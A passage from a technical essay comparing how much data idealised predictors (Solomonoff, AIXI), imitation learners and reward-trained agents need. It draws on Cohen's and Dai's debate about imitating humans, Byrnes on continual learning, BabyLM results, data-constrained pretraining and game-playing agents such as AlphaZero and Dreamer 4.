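|---|---|---|
| Time to compute it in general | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time when an efficient program generates the data | Polynomial | Exponential |
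| Proven loss bound | Deterministic data only | Also data that involve chance |

The pseudorandom sequence shows why these predictors need so much computation. The generator with the right seed built in is short and fast, so it has a substantial weight under either prior, and both predictors would learn the sequence after a few thousand mistakes at most. If secure generators exist, no efficient procedure could do that. Filan and colleagues prove, without assuming that secure generators exist, that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. The "polynomial" entry in the table leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program that generates the data. For a 128-bit seed, that factor alone makes the calculation infeasible.

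### AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, Hutter's own computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers every program of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per timestep. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof, in advance, that they never overestimate their own value. At each timestep, it takes the action of the admitted program with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates can be proved not to be too high.

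AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per timestep, apart from the search for proofs. With l = 100, it needs about 10³⁰ times as much computation as the agents it chooses among, and each extra bit doubles that factor. No imaginable computer could run AIXItl with l large enough to allow a program containing even the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for knowledge of English. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, but it doesn't help estimate how many timesteps a practical agent needs.

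MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011, runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the universal mixture with a much smaller mixture of trees, each of which predicts the next bit from the last few bits. A technique called context tree weighting averages over all these trees at once. If the trees look back at most ten bits, there are more than 2⁶⁰⁰ of them, but the program updates only 11 numbers per bit. To choose an action, it samples possible futures from its model instead of considering every one.

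The program learned several small games without being told the rules. It needed about 50,000 timesteps for a small maze, about half a million for noughts and crosses, and about five million for Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. A person can learn any of these within minutes from a page of instructions.

One of its designers has explained that, with a reasonable amount of data, the program can use only very simple structure. Where such structure is missing, it does little better than learning by rote. For example, it couldn't use image files to tell two faces apart. The designer expected a century of faster computers to improve its performance considerably, but not to bring it close to Solomonoff induction. The trees that describe a face in terms of its last few bits are enormous, and a learner confined to such trees has to see nearly every case before it can predict it. The learner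 needs far more observations than the ideal because it lacks a short hypothesis for the data, not because it lacks computation.

### The price of planning

Unlike a pure predictor, an agent also has to choose among plans. Cohen gave this as a reason to expect imitators to be competitive in *Just Imitate Humans?*. If a model of the world is about as hard to learn as a model of a few people, the agent needs more time overall because it also has to plan. Planning against opponents is in general PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods can take exponentially long. Cohen added that plans needn't be perfect and that rules of thumb can work very well.

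MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures instead of going through them all, but the usual form of this method tries every available action at least once. That is easy in noughts and crosses, but if an action is a message of just five characters, each with 256 possible values, there are about a trillion actions to try. An agent that writes to people needs a way to propose a few sensible messages, and a predictor of human writing is an obvious candidate.

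The imitator also has to do some planning. To predict Anna's next move in a chess game, it has to calculate something that gives the same answer as her thinking. But it only has to match the few lines she considers, and much of what she does relies on planning that she or other people did years ago. An agent can similarly reduce the search it needs for each later decision by training a network on the results of its own searches, as AlphaZero did. This moves most of the computation from acting to training.

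### A race between unequal teams

Cohen imagined a race in which a cautious project trains an imitator and has f times as much computing power as its most advanced reckless rival, which trains an agent. He assumed that the approximations that make one learner practical will also work for the other. On that assumption, if the agent needs more timesteps than the imitator, the reckless project will take at least f times as long as the cautious one.

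The argument is easier to check with the cost of a timestep written out. Let c_A and c_I be the computation that the agent and the imitator need per timestep of experience. Then

$$\frac{\text{time for the agent}}{\text{time for the imitator}}=f\times\frac{h+d}{h}\times\frac{c_A}{c_I}.$$

With f = 10, equal computation per timestep and d equal to a tenth of h, the agent takes 11 times as long as the imitator. If a rough model of people is enough and the agent needs only a twentieth of the imitator's timesteps, it takes half as long, and the reckless project finishes first. If planning then makes each of the agent's timesteps take 100 times as much computation, the agent takes 50 times as long as the imitator. A lead in computing power helps, but the number of timesteps needed or the computation per timestep could easily outweigh a modest f, and nobody knows the values of these two factors.

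The formula also assumes that an agent with more computing power gains experience faster. This is true of an agent that practises in a simulation, but not of an imitator that has to wait for people to type. If an accurate model of Anna takes two years of her typing, a project with ten times as many chips still has to wait two years. Cohen acknowledged that employing people complicates the calculation, and expected the imitators to need people less and less. The objection is weaker if existing text supplies most of the data.

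Finishing first would not be enough, because the cautious project would then have to use its imitators to stop the reckless one. Cohen estimated that it could run about f copies by the time the reckless agent was ready, and many more if running an imitator takes much less computation than training it. Cohen thought that seven billion copies would surely be enough, since each could monitor one person, that a thousand might be, and that even ten might be if they could earn money to buy more computers. Dai replied, and Cohen conceded, that the reckless project could also grow this way and probably start sooner, by building a profitable agent for jobs that require no model of people, which would need less computation than an imitator.

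### A crude search for a better learner

Dai's main objection to applying the argument in practice was that developers don't write efficient learners by hand. They use a crude method, such as evolution or gradient descent (which gradually adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error), with enough computation for it to produce something cleverer than itself. In *Just Imitate Humans?* Dai divided the path to a capable agent into two stages. First, the crude method produces an efficient learner, without needing data about people. Then the efficient learner studies the world and needs little data about the people in it. But a safe imitator has to fit people closely from the start, so the crude method itself must learn from data about people, and will need a lot of it.

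Suppose, using invented figures, that the crude method needs ten billion timesteps to learn what an efficient learner learns in ten million. If Dai is right, the agent needs only a thousandth as much data about people, and the estimates of h for the two ideals don't include this saving because a Solomonoff predictor is efficient from the start.

Cohen replied that this compares an untrained learner with a trained one, and that a general agent should be compared with a general predictor that has not yet studied anyone. Since an agent needs a predictor too, a predictor is no more complicated than an agent, so a crude search that can find an efficient agent should also be able to find an efficient predictor. That predictor could then study people as quickly as the agent does. Cohen thought the predictor would be easier to find than the agent, and remarked that mimicry is more common in nature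 than intelligence.

The reply seems right about the first stage. Dai's argument doesn't rule out a first stage for the imitator too, and if it has one, the thousandfold saving applies to both learners. The objection then depends only on how accurately each has to model people in the second stage. Language models have also developed differently from the way Dai described. Their first stage consists largely of predicting human text, and developers then turn the same network into an imitator or an agent, so data about people contribute to the agent from the beginning.

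*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) helps explain what the first stage achieves. It treats past data as a way to save time on new tasks and relates the greatest possible speed-up to the algorithmic information that the data share with the task. The leaked seed is a simple case. A search through all programs in order of length takes about 2^(|p|) attempts to reach a program p. If earlier learning supplies 30 bits of p, the search is about a billion times shorter. A learner with unlimited computation gains nothing from saving time, so this benefit doesn't appear in the theory of AIXI. For a practical learner, the speed-up may matter more than the reduction in uncertainty. The earlier data needn't be about people if they share structure with human behaviour.

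### Imitating somebody who is still learning

Anna also changes as she learns. If her company introduces new accounting software, she will be clumsy with it in the first week and quick by the third month. A Solomonoff predictor has no special difficulty with this, because one of its programs describes both Anna and how she learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a practical imitator can't do the same.

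Byrnes gives the example of a reinforcement learner that plays the video game Breakout, starting with random moves and improving over a million rounds of training. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, learns to predict the player's moves throughout this process, and its parameters are then frozen. To keep imitating the player, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of further changes to the player's parameters without changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

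Byrnes has suggested a similar test with AlphaZero. Its chess training stops at a rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster. Another network receives the complete record of that training and is then frozen, and the test is whether it can continue the improvement to 3,500. Byrnes is confident that it can't, though he grants that Solomonoff induction on an imaginary computer with unlimited power could. One critic answered that future imitators might succeed if they could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

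Several readers of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* attribute the difficulty to the network's design, not to imitation. A transformer processes each token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only about that many learning steps in one pass, however much text it is given. A network that fed the output of its later layers back into its earlier ones wouldn't have this limit. A transformer can also write notes and read them in later passes, which allows any number of successive steps, but each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens of notes hold at most about 170,000 bits, whereas AlphaZero's training adjusted tens of millions of parameters.

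Byrnes doubts that notes can replace changes to a network's parameters. He imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks to a network that has never seen the subject. Each time it reads them, it has one pass to understand eigenvectors, which make no sense without matrices, which are also new to it. It would have to read its own notes in the same way. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on the subject, though nobody has run the experiment. A reader replied that a network could learn, through reinforcement, to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that most research requires few concepts this new. Who is right may depend on how far a task departs from what the network already knows.

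One reader cited as a counterexample an experiment from research on networks that learn to learn by watching other learners. Byrnes asked whether the network (the student) ever did better than anything in the record of the learner it watched (the teacher). If the record stops while the teacher is still improving, a student will get past that point only if it has learned how to improve, and not just the teacher's best moves. After looking more closely, the reader agreed that the experiment's graph didn't settle whether the student had done so.

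The objection applies to an imitator whose parameters never change after training, like the frozen policy in Cohen's original proposal. HSIFAUH keeps updating whenever a real person chooses the action, so it can pick up what Anna learns about the accounting software, but only as fast as she learns it. A hundred copies that each run a hundred times faster than Anna would do ten thousand days of work in one day, but at the end they would know only what she had learned about the software by then, plus whatever they had written down.

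## How much data trained language models and game-playing agents have needed

Language models learn from far more text than any person could read. The openly released models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each learned from about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 from 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout from 40 trillion, according to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay disputes Byrnes's explanation of why neural networks need so much more data than people. At the earlier rate of 100 million characters a year, one person would need about 1.6 million years to type 40 trillion tokens.

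### Child-sized text

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which estimates that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The factor is higher for the models above. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens are more than 100,000 times what a child needs, and 40 trillion are about 300,000 times.

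These models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the ratio doesn't show how much text a network needs for a child's command of one language. The BabyLM Challenge tests this more directly. Entrants train networks on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English. One of the challenge's tests presents pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, and the network should give the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the leaderboard in early May 2026 was 80.75 per cent.

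A network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but it doesn't reliably learn to pick up new tasks from its prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, looked into testing the networks through prompts alone, without first training them further on each task, but concluded that so little text doesn't make this ability robust. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the child's 100 million words. Without this ability, a network imitating Anna can't adapt to her latest messages unless it is trained further.

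Some obvious ideas for helping the networks have disappointed. Many entrants put the easy text first, but the best entries in 2025 changed the network or its training objective instead. Networks that received corrections from a larger model generally did worse than those that learned from a fixed text. Edman and Fraser (2026) note in *Qwenfant* that some speech addressed to children even lowers scores on standard tests. Their multilingual entry scored 11 points above the baseline, mostly by summarising and translating the training text and reading it one character at a time.

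### Spending computation to save text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a network could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the network, but beyond some point the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The best loss with this approach was 5.4 bits per token.

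Penalising large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual made the loss fall steadily as the network grew, towards an estimated limit of 4.9 bits. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit to 4.6 bits. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, and 3.75 times as much to match the loss measured for an average of five networks.

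Averaging the outputs of three small networks gave better results than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The Solomonoff predictor also does better by averaging many hypotheses than by following the best one, though it gives them different weights, while Kim and colleagues weighted their networks equally. They also trained a single small network on text generated by an average of eight. It kept 83 per cent of the improvement and took less computation to run, which would be useful to anyone who wants to run many copies of an imitator.

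Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, cite Solomonoff induction as the motivation for a larger version of this idea. They made 256 passes through 100 million tokens and saved 128 networks during training. They couldn't weight the networks by program length, so they chose the weights that best predicted held-back text. The weighted average did as well as a simple baseline would with about 12 times as much text. Making 960 passes raised this factor only to 12.9. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that earlier recipes for 100 million tokens eventually do worse with more computation. Averaging networks and adjusting the training settings to their size removes this problem over the range they tested.

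The largest saving came with a language model that had already finished its general training. Kim and colleagues trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An average of eight such models scored 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection.

These methods make each token worth several times more, but they hardly change how quickly the loss falls as the text grows. Kim and colleagues fit the loss after D tokens with the formula

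$$L(D)=E+\frac{A}{D^{\alpha}},$$

where E is an estimated floor and α is between 0.23 and 0.24 for all their methods. Halving the gap to the floor therefore takes about 19 times as much text. In the K/e estimate for a Solomonoff predictor, halving the average excess loss takes only twice as much.

The formula also gives a rough h for predicting people's writing in general. At four characters per token, the usual approach is about 0.66 bits per character above the floor after 200 million tokens. If the curve continued, it would be about 0.04 bits above after 40 trillion tokens and would reach the earlier target of 0.01 bits only after about 10¹⁶, hundreds of times more than the largest of the collections above. This is a very long extrapolation from experiments with at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the floor is a guess. A Solomonoff predictor might also improve slowly on such text at first,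 because the limit K/n is weak until the text is longer than K, and people write about an enormous number of things.

### Networks trained on random programs

A network could also learn to imitate the Solomonoff predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Each sequence came from a new program, so memorising old sequences helped little, and the network had to infer from the first symbols what kind of program had produced them. In theory, a network with enough capacity that learned perfectly from unlimited data of this kind would make the same predictions as a Solomonoff predictor restricted to programs within the same limits of length and running time.

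The training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, each up to 256 symbols long, or about 16 billion symbols. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory would suggest. Every network had a lower loss than a bound calculated from the lengths of the programs, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call that bound loose. In a separate test on data from random trees, the kind of source that MC-AIXI-CTW assumes, the largest transformer matched the best possible predictor. But transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the maximum length in training.

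Training these networks took billions of symbols, but a trained network can adapt to a new program within a few hundred symbols, without changing its parameters. Generating random programs takes only computation, so training needs no data about people. If training produced a good general predictor, that predictor might then learn about Anna from relatively little typing.

The first difficulty is that small errors add up. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that an approximation's error at each timestep is added to Solomonoff's limit. An error of 0.01 at every timestep would add 10,000 over a million timesteps, and the total is bounded only if the errors shrink fast enough. The second difficulty is that random programs rarely resemble anything people do. Networks trained on them did only slightly better than chance-level predictors on a set of simple algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

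Later experiments trained networks on artificial data before ordinary text, but this has so far done little to reduce the amount of human text they need. Lee and colleagues used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a hidden local rule, and reported that the networks then learned language better. The LessWrong essay relies on this result as an example of easy progress. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced most of the gain, but found that it disappeared when they chose better starting values for the network's parameters. With the same total computation, repeated passes over 100 million tokens of real text reduced the loss more than any of the artificial data they tried. Artificial data did help when it came with extra computation and the network had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it had a billion.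 The networks also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they were trained on text.

### Games learned from reward

Agents that learn games from reward have often needed more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for about 13,300 years, by the essay's calculation. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself.

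Newer agents need much less because they learn a model of the game and use it to plan. A standard test allows 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 (2024) has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. A few games in which the agent scores far above the human raise the mean a lot. The agent beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but in *Private Eye*, which rewards long and careful exploration, it scores 100 points and the human about 70,000.

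Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, learned to predict what the screen would show next, and then practised in a simulation made from its own predictions. When only 100 of those hours included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements, it still learned most of how actions affect the game.

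Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of a comparison with people. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding it. A person replaying yesterday's conversation usually isn't taking in anything new, so imagined practice uses time they could have spent observing. Dreamer 4's imagined practice doesn't add to h or d, which count timesteps in the real environment, but it matters in a race between projects because it takes computation.

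### What a pass or fail mark can teach

Language models also learn from reward. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, perhaps writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a program marks the final answer right or wrong. If the chance of passing is p, the mark conveys on average at most

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\ \text{ bits}.$$

| Chance of passing | Information per mark, at most | Attempts per bit |
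|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits | 47,000 |

A pass-or-fail mark provides little information when the model almost always fails or almost always passes, because the result is easy to predict.

Text conveys far more information than a pass-or-fail mark. At about 1 bit per character, 10,000 tokens of text carry up to 40,000 bits. Much of that is chance, and a network can learn nothing general from it. But even if only 0.04 bits per character were left to learn, 10,000 tokens would supply about 1,600 bits, while the mark on an attempt of the same length supplies at most one.

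Giving more marks is one way to narrow this difference. If a teacher marked each of 50 steps in a solution, the marks could convey up to 50 bits. Many attempts also produce other evidence, such as an error message that names the faulty line. The usual training methods for language models adjust the network only according to the reward, and don't use such evidence to build a separate model of the environment. In this they resemble MERL, which would gain nothing from the manual for the lock. However, a language model can at least use an error message within the same attempt.

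A model that already knows a lot may also need very few bits. If earlier training has left it with 1,000 plausible ways to approach a problem, 10 bits are enough to pick one. Earlier training makes each attempt more informative as well. If it raises the chance of passing from one in a million to one in ten, a pass/fail mark conveys about 22,000 times as much information on average.

Bits also differ in usefulness. A page of text may teach a network the name of a minor river, while a mark always concerns whether the model did what its developers wanted. Each attempt yields few bits, which limits how much new knowledge marks can add, but a few marks can still change how a model uses the knowledge it has.

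### Childhood, evolution and the size of the brain

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap between people and networks comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. The essay cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed a simple video game so that its ladders, monsters and other objects were no longer recognizable. People took more than twenty minutes to finish the changed game, compared with under two for the original. A network trained from scratch was largely unaffected by most of these changes, because it had never used the missing clues.

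This is convincing for games and driving. For language, the essay has to show that a child's other experience makes up for the missing text. It estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this estimate the child has received 15 times as much data.

The result depends on what we count. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, as the essay acknowledges. If we instead use Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second for what people take in, a 12-year-old has absorbed about 2 billion bits, and the text is 80,000 times larger. This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because it counts everything in the text but only what the child absorbed.

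Byrnes offers a better test, pointing out that people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. He believes that more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he hasn't checked the figure. If he is right, a blind child receives less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, about a seventh of what is in the text. A lack of pictures can't be the main reason networks need so much text, though sensory data may help a sighted child learn what words mean.

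Evolution could supply some of the missing knowledge, though the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, some 26,000 times less than the text collection. But finding those bits took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. The essay concludes that developers would have to recreate at least part of that search. That conclusion is uncertain, because a person who understood how the brain learns could write the method down without repeating its evolution.

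The essay also points to the brain's size, since larger networks tend to need less data. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest language models have parameters. But the experiments on limited text suggest that size alone explains little. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large network gets 2.3 times as much from its text as the usual approach does, and that an infinite number of infinitely large networks gets about 5 times as much, both far short of a factor of 100,000. The brain may still use its size in a way that current training methods don't.

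Byrnes argues that no known method could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. In reply, the essay gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a large improvement on current systems, but two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than 30 hours.

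The fairest comparison may be how quickly people and models learn something new once both have broad prior experience. A large language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, much as a child learns the word "zebra" from one picture. But the BabyLM networks, trained on about as many words as a child has heard, can't do this reliably. Prior experience therefore explains why a teenager learns to drive faster than an untrained network, but not why children become quick learners after so much less language than a large model is trained on.

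### Text first, reward second

A language model's two training stages, first on human text and then by reward, look like the h and the much smaller d in Cohen's account of AIXI. A calculation with an invented figure gives this comparison some support. If a model makes 100 million marked attempts in the reward stage, the marks convey at most 100 million bits, less than a millionth of the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in its text. Nearly everything the model knows about people must then come from the text.

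But h and d count timesteps, not bits, so the reward stage can be long even though it adds few bits. If each of the 100 million attempts is 10,000 tokens long, the stage takes a trillion timesteps. If each is 100,000 tokens long, it takes ten trillion, a quarter as many as 40 trillion tokens of text. Training by reward became central to building leading models in 2025, and together with text prediction it now accounts for almost all of the computation used to build them.

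The order of the two stages may also reflect price more than what an agent has to learn first. Billions of people had already written the text, and developers could collect it for far less than paying people to write it. Without the internet, developers might have started with games and simulated worlds. The text also records many results of people's actions, in forms such as recipes, bug reports and negotiating advice, so a model that learns to predict it learns about the world as well as about people.

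Predicting text also differs from imitating Anna. A record of her policy would include what was on her screen before each keystroke, while most text on the internet includes only what somebody wrote. The network learns mainly what many writers have in common and may learn nothing about her. Its training therefore corresponds to the shared part of the earlier formula for many people, and the part specific to Anna still has to come from her own record or her messages in the prompt.

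The reward stage is a poor test of how well a model deals with people. Developers concentrate on mathematics and programming because a program can easily check the answers. If a model needs little further training to solve equations, we can't infer from that how much it would need to win over a suspicious supplier.

Agents for games show how much the balance between the two stages can vary.

| Agent | Learning from human play | Learning from reward |
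|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | None | About 2 hours per Atari game |
| AlphaZero | None | About 40 million games against itself |
| AlphaStar | About 18 years | About 13,300 years against versions of itself |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours | No further play, only imagined practice |

EfficientZero V2 and AlphaZero needed no data about people, so for them d is negative. AlphaStar's training is the closest match to the order in Cohen's account, but its second stage was about 700 times as long as its first. AlphaStar was trained to reach the top league rather than average play, and it could practise against itself without waiting for human opponents. This ratio may therefore not apply to an agent that has to learn from real people.

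Dreamer 4 fits Cohen's expectation of a small d best, since it needed no further timesteps in the game after learning to predict it. But the people in its recordings had found diamonds, and the recordings marked such events, which gave the agent its rewards. If nobody had found any, Dreamer 4 would have had to explore the game to learn where the diamonds were.
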